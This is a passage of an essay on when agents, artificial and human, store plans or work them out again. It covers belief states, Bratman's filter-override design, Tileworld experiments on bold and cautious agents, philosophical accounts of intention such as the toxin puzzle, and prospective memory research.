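b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σ b(s) p(s′ | s, a) P(o | s, a, s′), where the sum runs over s

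and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the agent's world model is right, the belief state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. The Markov argument then applies again, with belief states in place of states, and the best action depends only on the current belief.

Suppose again that the notice of the manager's approval vanishes from the screen, and that the assistant has an 80% chance of seeing it first. The approval still arrives with probability 0.5 in each hour. After one hour without seeing a notice, the approval has either arrived unseen (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) or not arrived (0.5), so the assistant should put the probability that it has arrived at 0.1/0.6, or one in six. If the assistant did see the notice, the probability is 1, and it should send the slides. At a probability of one in six, sending is worth 5 points on average (10 if the slides are approved and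 4 if they are not). Waiting an hour is worth 6.75 even if the assistant then sends the slides regardless, so it should wait.

If an agent's belief state includes the user's request and the relevant facts, the agent can work out the plan "send on approval" again whenever it has to act, so it does not need to store the plan.

Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, tested an agent of roughly this kind. Each simulated day it had to cross a grid from its home to some food. It could sense only the neighbouring cells, and its estimate of its own position drifted as it moved. Some of the barriers moved overnight, but the food usually stayed in place. The agent remembered what it had found at each location, kept updating how much it trusted those memories, and used them to build a map and plan a route when it needed one. In the larger and more obstructed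 grids, agents of this type reached the food in less than a twentieth of the steps that simpler agents took, as long as the barriers did not change too fast and the position estimate was not too poor. This is good evidence for storing facts, but weaker evidence on whether to store routes, because Madani and colleagues counted steps and did not count the computation used in planning.

Working out the plan again fails when the agent cannot keep enough of the facts. A full belief state over 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion entries, so real agents keep summaries, and a summary may leave out the fact that the plan depended on. A plan is often much shorter than the evidence for it. The assistant might read forty messages, find in one that the client's lawyer wants a file nobody can edit, and settle on a one-line plan, "Send a PDF." Some language models are now designed to drop the evidence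 and keep only a digest. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) had a model go over its recent input several times offline and write the result into a fast-changing part of its weights before clearing the working memory that held the input.

Working out the plan again can also take too long. If an agent needs four minutes to work out the download link and the client's meeting starts in two, it will be late even if it has all the facts.

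Finally, the agent may be unable to repeat the reasoning, for example because the colleague who answered its questions in the morning has left. A language model that samples its words at random may also reach a different conclusion the second time, which may conflict with anything it has already done based on the first.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, found signs of this last problem. They had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, play Crafter, a survival game, and search for a target in a graph that it could see only in part. The model either never wrote a plan, wrote one before every action, or wrote one at fixed intervals and followed it in between. In both environments it did best at intermediate intervals. In the graph search, the agent that planned before every action also retraced its steps the most. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this partly to instability,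 a cost that grows with the frequency of replanning and with the share of poor plans. They define the benefit of a new plan as

E[V(context, new plan) − V(context, existing plan)],

where V is the expected future reward, and argue that an agent should replan only when this exceeds the cost in computation, delay and instability. The existing plan usually gets worse as the world moves on, so the benefit tends to grow with time and after surprises. The agents were already carrying out the plans that they kept, so the experiment does not cover a plan that lies idle. It does show that working a plan out again can make behaviour worse even when the environment pauses for the agent to think.

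### Plans that limit further thinking

A stored plan can also help before the agent uses it, because an agent that has adopted a plan can ignore options that conflict with it. Bratman and colleagues designed their 1988 agent around this benefit.

In their design, a means-end reasoner generates ways to fill in each partial plan, and an opportunity analyser generates new options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then checks every option against the plans the agent has already adopted, and normally rejects those that conflict. In deliberation, the agent weighs the remaining options against each other and adds the best one to its plans. If the assistant has promised to email the slides today, it can turn down a proposal to shut the mail server for the afternoon without weighing the pros and cons.

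If twenty conflicting options turn up during the wait, and weighing each one takes 3 units of effort but filtering it out takes only 1, the plan saves 40 units before the assistant carries it out. This saving depends on the filter taking much less effort than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for instance, a quick test for whether two actions overlap in time, and they accept that a quick filter may sometimes pass an option that conflicts or block one that does not. A shelved plan gives no such saving, because the agent has not settled on it and so has no reason to exclude options that conflict with it.

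An agent that filtered out every conflicting option would be in trouble when something important came up. The design therefore includes a filter override, which works alongside the filter and looks for signs that a conflicting option deserves attention after all. If it finds one, deliberation compares the option with the existing plan, and may still decide to keep the plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders its plan for a conflicting option, and bold when it does not. Their example is Rosie, a repair robot on its way to replace the picture tube in a faulty display:

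| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the deliberation costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, the deliberation changes nothing |
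| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better, and comparing them would be easy | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| There is a spare tube, slightly better, but comparing them would hold up important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case Rosie uses a tube that it would have rejected on reflection, but Bratman and colleagues do not count this against its design. They also argue that no override can get every case right, because one that picked out exactly the options worth switching to would leave nothing for deliberation to do. The designer can only choose which mistakes Rosie will make more often. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it sees an alternative, and if they are all much alike, it should probably carry on with its plan.

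### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

How bold an agent should be is partly an empirical question, and Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation to study it. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. Each hole is worth points, and holes appear and disappear while the agent is thinking or moving. In one version, deliberation ranks each hole by its score divided by a measure of the travel involved, which is the agent's distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs. A hole worth 12 points that is four steps away and needs two tiles, each one step from it, gets 12/(4 + 2 + 2) = 1.5. The override uses a simpler test and reopens deliberation when a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a margin the experimenter can set.

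Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a fixed schedule for reconsidering plans. According to Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, cautious agents reconsidered at every tick, bold agents only after finishing what they had set out to do, and a third type after a fixed number of ticks. In Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

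A small calculation shows why the rate of change matters, and also why it is not the only thing that does. Suppose a hole is always ten steps away when an agent picks it. The bold agent chooses once and walks all ten steps even if the hole vanishes on the way. The cautious agent chooses again before every step, and as soon as its hole has vanished it starts towards a new one. The average number of ticks per filled hole is then:

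| Ticks needed to choose | Chance per tick that the hole vanishes | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 96 | 54 |
| 1 | 1% | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 128 | 476 |

When choosing takes little time, the rate of change determines which agent does better, as in Kinny and Georgeff's results. If choosing takes as long as a step, the bold agent does better at both rates, because the cautious agent spends so long thinking that it hardly ever reaches a hole in time.

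Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, later repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to monitor its fuel, match the shapes of tiles to holes and build stockpiles. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. More committed agents tended to score higher, and the difference between the most and least committed was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates. In the slowest world the scores varied too much to tell the two agents apart, and in the fastest both did very badly.

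As the rate of change increased, the advantage of commitment rose, peaked and then fell, but it never became negative. Pollack attributes the rise to the growing number of options to filter out and the shrinking time for thinking about them. The fall comes from missed opportunities, which matter more when an agent can complete only a few of the tasks it meets. This seems to conflict with the finding that cautious agents do better in very fast worlds. One possible reason is that her agents had more to think about, so reconsidering took them longer. The two experiments also implemented commitment differently, which makes their rates of change hard to compare. Both support storing plans in a world that changes at a moderate pace, at least for agents whose thinking takes time away from acting.

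### Deciding when to reconsider

A designer who fixes an agent's boldness in advance has to guess how fast its world will change. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, instead let the agent decide when to reconsider its plan as it goes along. The agent treats deliberation as a possible action, whose value is the expected improvement in what it does next minus what it loses by spending the time. It deliberates when this value is higher than that of carrying on with its plan. In their Tileworld tests, such an agent outperformed agents with fixed boldness. However, the agent must already know the statistics of how its world changes, and these must stay the same.

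Cariani is sceptical of this line of work. He argues that once the estimates are crude enough to take little computation, the agent is just reacting to a few telling features of its surroundings, and there is little point in calling this reasoning about reasoning. He also rejects the more obvious rule that an agent should reconsider when some new option is sufficiently more desirable overall. Deliberation is how an agent works out how desirable an option is overall, so an override that followed this rule would save almost no deliberation.

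His own proposal is to compare options on one point at a time, using only what the agent knows at little or no cost. He calls these points the known determinants of desirability. In Tileworld they include the score of a hole and its distance. If dᵢ measures an option on determinant i, the agent should reconsider when, for at least one i,

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ,

where τᵢ is a threshold for that determinant. The new option must also answer the same question as the current intention, such as which hole to fill next. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole worth 5 points, six steps away, when one worth 7 points appears nine steps away. With a threshold of 1 on points, the agent reconsiders. If it then ranks the holes by points per step, it finds 0.83 for the old one and 0.78 for the new, and carries on as before. The deliberation was wasted, but the test that prompted it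 took a single subtraction.

The rule takes little computation, applies to many kinds of task, and includes Pollack and Ringuette's override as a special case. But an option that is slightly better on every point may never reach any threshold, even if it is much better overall. The more determinants an agent tracks, the more often one of them will set off a false alarm. Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and Cariani has yet to test the rule in simulations, which he regards as urgent. Perhaps more importantly for stored plans, the override reacts only to better alternatives. A plan can become outdated without any alternative appearing, as when the file-sharing service closes, so an agent needs a separate check for that. Bratman and colleagues likewise list monitoring existing plans as a separate design problem.

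### Thinking before the question arrives

Language model systems can also use idle time to prepare. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models think about material before anyone asked a question about it. They split mathematics problems into a background and a question. During "sleep" the model received only the background, drew inferences that seemed likely to be useful, and rewrote the background to include them. It then needed much less further reasoning to answer the question from the new version. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. A model could work out in advance that Bob, who goes second, can win whenever the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. The question asks how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens Bob can win, and answering it then mostly requires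 counting.

On two sets of such problems, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation at question time, not counting the work done beforehand. To include that work, Lin and colleagues assumed that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much as computing in idle time. With ten questions about the same background, the average cost per question then fell by a factor of up to 2.5. The method was less attractive with fewer questions, as the cost formula predicts when c is spread over fewer uses. It helped more when the question was easier to predict from the background. When the models could do a lot of reasoning at question time, advance preparation sometimes made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the extra material was distracting. Stored work can evidently do some harm even when it is accurate and up to date.

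Even so, the model is storing an inference here, not a plan. The rule about remainders describes the game but prescribes no action. It has no trigger, so the model does nothing with it until somebody asks. It also stays true if the user loses interest in the game, whereas a plan to send slides lapses when the user cancels the request, even if the facts behind it still hold. An inference may also help with unforeseen questions, while a plan is mostly useful for its own goal. The cost formula applies to both inferences and plans.

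Some newer systems store both inferences and plans. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that predicts what its user will need next and uses idle time to prepare for it. The assistant scores each predicted need on relevance, timeliness, the gap in its own knowledge and how much the preparation would add, and prepares only for needs that score high enough. These scores serve as rough estimates of p and G. In simulated conversations, the assistant cut the average number of turns needed to complete a task from 8.1 to 6.9. It can deliver the prepared material immediately, file it silently, or queue it for a later reply. Filed material is a stored inference, while a queued item is already a small deferred plan because it includes an action and an occasion for taking it.

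## Must a stored plan carry a commitment, or is a record enough?

An item in an assistant's queue records an action and an occasion for it. When the occasion comes, one assistant might act because it already decided to, while another might treat the item as a record of an earlier decision and decide again whether to act. Both save the work of planning, so the cost formula gives the same result for each. The two are likely to behave differently when their preferences change during the wait, or when someone else is counting on the plan.

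### Settling the matter now or deciding each time

A 2026 conference paper, *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, calls the two positions the distal and the proximal conception of action over time. On the distal conception, an agent can decide now what it will do much later, without reevaluating the intention at every choice in between. On the proximal conception, every decision concerns the next action. A long project is a series of such decisions, and memory contributes only a map of the options, with facts and values attached.

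Bratman's planning theory is the best-known distal account. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people plan ahead instead of deciding when the time comes to act. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which is often short at the moment of action. The other is that people need to coordinate with each other and with themselves at other times. For example, if Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening and to meet an old friend that afternoon, these plans rule out the afternoon limousine to the airport, so he only has to choose between a cab and a bus.

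This works only if people do not keep reopening their intentions. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected. The plan is still possible, but the case for it is weaker. Bratman thinks it can be reasonable to buy the ticket anyway, even if reconsidering would have led to a different choice, because reconsidering takes effort and may upset other plans. He judges habits of reconsideration by their long-run effects, not case by case. The one exception is that an agent has to reconsider if it is obvious that a change of plan would be worth the trouble and the agent has no reason to distrust its own judgement.

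Donald Davidson gives intentions less stability. He compared an intention to an "interim report", which has no more staying power than the reasons behind it. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), discusses resolutions, which are intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have later. He argues that it can be rational to keep a resolution by not reconsidering it, even if the person would give in after reconsidering. Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, explains that this kind of stability is puzzling because it seems that the person who has to act should be the one to judge what it is rational to do.

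The proximal side has no such puzzle. The philosopher Chandra Sripada defends a version of it called valuationism in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025). *Beyond Deliberation*, another 2026 conference paper, summarizes valuationism as the view that people consult representations of value at each decision, and that intentions explain little about what they do. A companion article, *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), reviews the evidence that people compare very different goods on a single scale. Activity in parts of the brain such as the ventral striatum rises with the expected value of food, money and social rewards, and predicts which of them people choose.

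Valuationism allows that people plan. Sripada's slides for a talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, list planning and executive control among the abilities of a complex reinforcement learning agent. But valuationism suggests that a plan influences an agent only through the value of carrying it out. The brain studies do not settle this, because they mostly concern choices between goods available at the time, with no earlier decision to keep or break.

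### Grünbaum's argument

Thor Grünbaum, in *Memory and Commitment to Do*, argues for the distal view from the way people remember their plans. The argument has three premises:

1. People often return to an interrupted task, or carry out a plan they made earlier, without deciding again whether to do it.
2. A stored description of the task cannot explain this, because an agent that retrieves the description still has to work out what it means and decide whether to act on it.
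3. If agents decided again every time they remembered a plan, their plans would not be stable.

Grünbaum concludes that people must retain the commitment itself. On this view, which Grünbaum calls the state-transition account, a person remembers an intention when a standing commitment becomes active, not by learning that they once had one. In one example, someone stops for lunch halfway through assembling a piece of Ikea furniture and afterwards just carries on.

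The first premise accurately describes how such moments feel, but a decision may still take place. If the brain took half a second to compare the value of carrying on with the value of doing something else, the person would still feel that they had made no decision. The two accounts predict different behaviour. If a slightly more attractive activity turned up during lunch, someone who decides afresh should often switch to it, whereas someone with a standing commitment should switch only for a much more attractive one.

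Grünbaum supports the second premise with the example of Leonard Shelby, the main character of *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When Shelby finds the words "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether they express an intention he has yet to carry out, one he has already carried out, or an order for someone else. He has to interpret the note and deliberate about it. Grünbaum then imagines the notes stored inside Shelby's head. This "internalist Shelby" has a long-term memory for facts and events but none for commitments, and Grünbaum thinks he would still have to interpret each message and deliberate about it.

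The film is weaker support than it looks. Shelby's doubts concern missing information, and a note that included who wrote it, for whom, and whether the job is done would settle them. Bei and colleagues' separate set of pending intentions provides roughly this information for a software assistant. Internalist Shelby would have even more information, since he would remember making the decision and his reasons for it. But even a perfect record only describes the agent, who could believe "I decided to do this, and I have not done it yet" and still not act.

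Whether the third premise holds depends on how often the agent retrieves the plan and what it does then. If the slides assistant reads its note once, at 15:00, and spends a minute deciding, this does little harm. But Grünbaum points out that agents also need to recall their intentions while planning other things that might conflict with them. Suppose the assistant recalls the slides 20 times in a day, and each time it decides afresh, with a 2% chance of changing its decision for no good reason. The chance that it keeps the plan all day is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. So the premise is plausible for plans that come up often. The premise does not count against every kind of checking, because an assistant can confirm that the user has not cancelled the request without reconsidering whether the request was a good idea.

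### A rule of trusting one's notes

Grünbaum claims that electronic reminders and calendars would not be enough for someone with no internal memory for commitments at all. People who rely on their diaries, and go when they see "dentist, 14:00", are not a counterexample, since ordinary diary users have some internal memory for commitments.

A harder case is an agent that has no memory for particular commitments but has a firm habit of doing what its calendar lists unless something is plainly wrong. At 14:00, this agent would not deliberate about whether to keep an appointment listed for that time. It would keep appointments about as well as anyone else, and it could check the calendar before accepting new ones.

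The habit cannot be another note. If the agent carried a card saying "Follow your calendar", it would have to interpret the card and decide whether to obey it, and a second card about obeying the first would raise the same problem. At some point the agent has to be disposed to act without consulting a further record. Grünbaum is therefore right that records alone are not enough. But a single general disposition can serve any number of records, so it does not follow that each plan needs its own special memory. Commitment requires only that the agent has settled what it will do and need not decide again when the time comes, and an agent with this habit and a calendar meets that requirement.

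How well this arrangement works depends on how reliable the records are. In the film, Shelby follows a misleading clue that he planted for himself earlier. Hinchman, in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, explains the stability of intentions by the trust that the person who acts has in the earlier self who decided. Applied to diaries, this suggests that an entry differs from a message in a bottle mainly because people have grounds to trust its author. The arrangement also depends on how readily the agent applies the "unless something is plainly wrong" clause. An agent that applies it too readily is back to reconsidering everything, and one that never applies it will turn up at a dental practice that it knows has closed.

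With or without a calendar, an agent has to get from a general plan to a particular act. Wu, in *Movements of the Mind. Post 3*, describes this as a short inference. Someone intends to act on things of a certain kind, perceives that something is of that kind, and so intends to act on it. The slides assistant intends to send the slides on approval, sees that this message is the approval, and so intends to send them now. The inference doesn't require the assistant to reconsider whether to send them, and it works equally well whether the general intention comes from a special store or from a calendar and a habit.

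### A costly task due by Friday

*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* argues that the proximal view cannot explain the everyday ability to plan a burdensome task for early in the week and then do it. In its example, an agent has to finish such a task before Friday. It can put the task off each day from Monday to Thursday, but the longer it waits, the greater the risk that something will prevent it. The paper cites psychological research showing that people have this ability.

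An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Finishing the task is worth 10 and the effort subtracts 4, but on the day itself the effort seems to subtract 6. Each day of delay brings a 10% chance that the agent can no longer do the task.

| Day of doing the task | Value as seen on Sunday | Value as seen on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Tuesday | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Wednesday | 4.9 | 4.9 |
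| Thursday | 4.4 | 4.4 |

On Sunday, Monday looks like the best day for the task, but by Monday it looks like the worst, so an agent that decides afresh will wait. It will wait again on Tuesday and Wednesday for the same reason, then do the task on Thursday if it still can, which has a 73% chance. An agent that foresees these delays will still wait on Monday, because it expects 4.4 from doing the task on Thursday and only 4 from doing it at once. An agent that always subtracted 4 for the effort would do the task on Monday without any commitment, because acting then would be worth 6 and waiting a day would be worth 5.4. In this version, commitment therefore helps only because the agent's preferences shift, and the Markov argument for forgetting plans assumes that they do not.

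A reinforcement learning theorist could explain the people who do the task on Monday by saying that their choice reveals their true preferences, so the task cannot have been so burdensome after all. The paper rejects this explanation, and an obvious complaint is that it accounts for how people resist temptation by denying that there was any. A reply could draw on Sripada's 2026 article, which distinguishes value as an economist's summary of what people choose from value as a quantity that the brain represents and that causes the choice. On the second reading, the explanation is testable, though someone still has to do the test. It would be false if measurements on Monday morning showed a lower value for the task than for putting it off, and people did the task anyway.

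The theorist might instead appeal to meta-control, which means choosing how to make decisions. An agent that works out the rising risk of delay might adopt a policy of doing burdensome tasks on the day it planned to. But if it reconsiders the policy on Monday, breaking it looks better than keeping it. Another of Sripada's distinctions, between using value while learning and using it at the moment of decision, suggests how the agent could avoid this problem. By the agent's values on Sunday, the policy yields 6 on average and deciding each day yields 4.4, so an agent could learn the policy over many weeks and then follow it without comparing values on the day. This is probably the theorist's best reply. However, the agent can only follow such a policy if it remembers which day it planned to act, so it ends up with a record and a habit of acting on it, much like the agent with the calendar.

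The remaining suggestion uses successor representations. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to reach every other state, and it calculates the state's value by multiplying these figures by the rewards. An agent that simulated doing the task early could build up such figures and perhaps join the steps into a chunk that keeps running once it starts. Such a chunk would explain why the agent carries on after beginning the task, but not why it begins on Monday. And if the agent multiplies the stored figures by Monday's inflated negative reward for the task, it will still be tempted not to begin.

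The theorist could reply that the chunk starts on Sunday. In reinforcement learning, an option is a course of action with its own stopping condition, and a designer can make an agent follow an option to the end without evaluating it again. "Rest until nine on Monday, then do the task" would be such an option. It would get the task done, but the agent would have decided on Sunday what to do on Monday, which is what the distal view says people can do. The paper's argument therefore succeeds against agents that evaluate every next action afresh and use memory only for facts and events, but it does not show that reinforcement learning cannot produce an agent with commitments.

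*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) explains resistance to temptation differently. Bratman imagines someone who likes to work after dinner and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During the meal a second glass seems better, just this once. Bratman presumes in favor of following the policy, but thinks a clear present preference normally overrides it, because keeping to a policy for its own sake would be "policy worship". But this diner knows they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. People who plan identify with how they will see matters later, so the expected regret can take away the present preference's authority.

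A valuationist could subtract regret from the value of waiting. If putting off the task brought regret worth 1.5, the value of waiting until Tuesday would fall to 3.9, and the agent would do the task on Monday. But the agent should still give in to a strong enough craving on this view. Bratman does not treat regret as another value to weigh against the craving, so for him a stronger craving need not make it any more rational to give in.

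### Does an intention end deliberation?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, from the same 2026 conference, uses reinforcement learning to argue against the planning theory. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. Its evidence comes from two-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which options come next. Suppose the left button leads to a good set of options, worth 8, with probability 0.7 and otherwise to a poor set, worth 2, while the right button has these probabilities reversed. The left button is then worth 6.2 on average and the right 3.8. When experimenters change the probabilities or the rewards, people's first choices change accordingly, which suggests that they are using a model.

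The paper disagrees with Bratman on two points. He holds that forming an intention ends deliberation and that planning the details comes afterwards. If planning is simulation, and simulating includes weighing the outcomes, then deliberation continues for as long as planning does, and an intention can at best arise at the same time. Bratman also holds that an intention turns the agent's attention from ends to means. But a simulation already contains the means, so the agent selects ends and means together. For example, someone who decides to get a drink chooses among packages that include the arm movements.

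The experiments show that people simulate before they choose, but not that planning is only simulation. The choices also follow so quickly that nobody has to keep a decision for later. Bratman could agree that deliberation is simulation and still ask what remains afterward. If nothing does, the slides assistant has to run the simulation again at 15:00. The second conclusion is more plausible, since nobody would settle on a flight without assuming that there was some way to reach the airport. But in Bratman's example, the choice between the cab and the bus came later, with the flight already settled.

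### Intentions that change in storage

*Beyond Deliberation* argues that an intention probably changes even when the agent isn't thinking about it, though both sides tend to assume that it stays the same. For example, someone might settle on a career and then go months without reconsidering it or learning anything decisive, yet find that the plan no longer motivates her when it next comes up.

The paper proposes three processes that could do this while a person is at rest. The brain replays past experiences and adjusts the value it attaches to the plan. Feelings attached to the plan change, which affects how strongly it motivates the person and how easily it comes to mind. Memories also lose detail and become more abstract over time. An intention to take a job at a particular firm might become an intention to have a certain kind of career, and a similar job elsewhere, previously ruled out,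 would then be an option. None of this is deliberation, because the person reaches no conclusion that she would recognise as her own. On the paper's account, she starts to deliberate only when the changes are large enough to set off a signal, such as a feeling of conflict.

*Beyond Deliberation* combines the two views. It accepts valuationism's account of how values change, but keeps intentions as filters that exclude inconsistent options before the agent works out their value. A mechanism that responded only to value could not do this, since the agent might value an excluded option highly. The experimental evidence for the proposal comes from general research on memory and learning, so it is still a conjecture that stored intentions change in these ways.

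If the conjecture is right, it complicates the state-transition account, because the commitment that becomes active may not be the one the agent formed. A written record has an advantage here, since the diary entry still names the firm even if its author no longer cares which firm it is. Makowski makes a related complaint that the planning theory leaves out plans that people abandon without reconsidering them.

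### The toxin puzzle

A thought experiment in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) separates forming a plan from having a reason to carry it out. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. If they do, they will receive the money in the morning, hours before they are due to drink the toxin, and will then be free to change their mind.

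Anyone who plans to collect the million and then pour the toxin away does not intend to drink it. The money will or will not be in the account by the afternoon, so drinking the toxin then can make no difference. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or hiring a hitman to enforce the plan. Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, because an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it gives no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* notes that most philosophers, though not all, agree that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention just by deciding to.

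The person could easily choose a glass, set a time and enter it all in a diary, but this would be a shelved plan, and the scanner would not detect an intention to drink. A firm enough habit of following the diary would win the million, provided that the habit still held in the afternoon, when the person knows that the money is safe and that drinking will do no good.

Edward McClennen thinks it would be rational to have such a habit and act on it, because people who stick to their plans in cases like this end up richer. Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* draws on David Gauthier for a condition that supports the same answer. It can be rational to make a commitment and keep it, even when another action would then be better, as long as the agent expects to do better than if it had made no commitment. This case meets the condition, since a million dollars and a day of illness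 is better than neither. Bratman disagrees because drinking is obviously pointless by the afternoon, and he thinks people must reconsider in such cases. The appeal to regret does not support drinking either. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) make it a condition that the agent would be glad at the end to have kept the resolution and would regret having broken it, but an agent who got the million dollars and avoided the illness would have little to regret.

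Bratman allows that a designer of artificial agents might reasonably choose differently. A person who accepts a rule because it has good results is in an awkward position when breaking it would obviously have better results. The designer only has to ask which rule will work best over the machine's lifetime, and can build it in even if it will sometimes make the machine drink the toxin.

### When others rely on the plan

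Nobody is waiting for the toxin drinker, but most people's plans involve others. Bratman's example is a person who arranges to meet a friend for lunch. Suppose the friend gains 10 from the meeting and loses 4 by making the journey. The friend should set out only if the chance that the other person will come is above 40%. If the other person drops the plan whenever something more attractive comes up, and this happens on 70% of days, the friend should stay at home. If the other person cancels only in emergencies, lunch goes ahead and both benefit. The benefit comes from that person's habit of keeping to plans, even on days when nothing else comes up and the habit doesn't change what they do.

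A proximal agent would often keep the appointment too. Once the friend is sitting in the restaurant, any sensible valuation would include the harm of letting them down. But nobody is waiting yet when the friend decides whether to set out, so the friend needs some way to predict what the other person will do. A shared calendar helps only if the friend believes its owner acts on the entries. Similarly, if the user tells the client to expect the slides today, the client may arrange a meeting around them. The assistant's download-link plan could not support that arrangement, however carefully the assistant had worked it out, because nobody has decided to use it.

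The same holds for someone who has to rely on their own later decisions. Bratman gives the example of writing a book, which demands sacrifices long before they produce any results. Those sacrifices are easier to justify for someone who knows they will not treat every new piece of information as an excuse to stop.

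## How do people remember to act later?

A person can be fully committed to meeting a friend for lunch and still forget to go. Such failures are common even when a lot is at stake. *Prospective Memory*, a handbook chapter by Bayen, Rummel and colleagues, cites a study of patients with chronic diseases in which 62% reported at least one unintentional lapse in taking their medication within four weeks. The true rate may be higher, since people seem to notice only about a third of such lapses afterwards.

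Most of these patients probably knew their prescription well. The hard part is remembering to take the pills at breakfast, while making toast and looking for the car keys.

### One task inside another

Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced the standard experiment on prospective memory in 1990. The experimenter asks participants to do something when a certain cue appears, then keeps them busy with another task, called the ongoing task. Nobody points out the cue when it comes. The original ongoing task was a test of short-term memory, as *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes* notes.

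Later versions often use lexical decision, in which participants press one key if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. They may also be told to press a third key if the word names an animal. When "tiger" appears, the key for words is still a correct answer to the ongoing task, so participants can easily press it and move on. *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* stresses that participants get no reminder of the extra instruction during the task.

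Researchers usually report the hit rate, which is the proportion of cues that get the right response. But someone can miss "tiger" either because they have forgotten that there is anything extra to do or because they do not recognise the word as one of their cues. Rebekah Smith and Ute Bayen built a model that separates the two. Let P be the probability that a participant remembers there is an extra task, M the probability that they then correctly tell whether an item is a cue, and g the probability that they guess "cue" when they cannot tell. Then

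hit rate = P[M + (1 − M)g].

With P = 0.8, M = 0.9 and g = 0.1, the hit rate is 73%. It is also 73% with P = 0.9 and M = 0.79, so we cannot tell from the hit rate alone which part failed. The false alarm rate, P(1 − M)g, does differ, at 0.8% in the first case and 1.9% in the second. Smith and Bayen applied the model to a demanding version of the experiment in which older adults did worse than younger ones. Bayen and colleagues report that the whole difference was in P. The older participants could recognise the cues as well as the younger ones, but thought of the extra task less often.

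### Clocks and simulated weeks

Animal names and bakeries are event triggers. To study time triggers, experimenters typically hide the clock and let participants press a key to see it, so they can count how often participants check. In one such study, participants had to pull a lever every one or two minutes during a working-memory task.

Time-based tasks are usually harder than event-based ones, presumably because nothing on the screen marks the moment. But *Poorer event-based compared to time-based prospective memory* found the opposite when people did simulated household chores on a computer, so which kind is harder depends on the setting. People can also change one kind of task into the other. For example, someone who has to phone at noon may decide to phone when the church bells ring.

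Virtual Week, a board game that Peter Rendell and Fergus Craik introduced in 2000, combines both kinds of trigger. Players roll a die to move a token around a board marked with the hours of the day, and each circuit is one day. As the ongoing task, they draw cards about everyday events, such as meals, and make small choices about them. They must also tell the experimenter when an errand is due. Some errands recur daily, like taking medication at breakfast, while others come up only once. *PM-Bench* tests language models on a similar week.

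Older players did worse than younger ones in the game, but when Rendell and Craik gave people comparable errands in their own lives, the older participants did better. Bayen and colleagues report that, across the field, older adults generally do worse than younger adults in the laboratory but as well or better outside it. Routines, reminders and motivation may all contribute to this difference. A laboratory score is therefore a poor guide to how reliably someone keeps appointments.

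### What brings the intention back?

Smith argues that people must devote some attention to an intention before its cue appears. A cyclist who wants to buy bread on the way home will ride past the bakery unless they watch for it as well as the traffic, though they may be only barely aware of watching.

Smith thinks this preparatory attention starts when a person enters a context in which the cue is likely, so they don't need to watch for a bakery through a whole working day, which nobody could do. To test this, Smith, Hunt and Murray showed students photographs of their campus and asked whether each contained more than five people. The students also had to remember to get money at a particular cash machine. This extra task slowed their answers less when the photographs followed the order of a real walk than when the order was random. In the walk order, their answers slowed as the photographs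 got closer to the machine.

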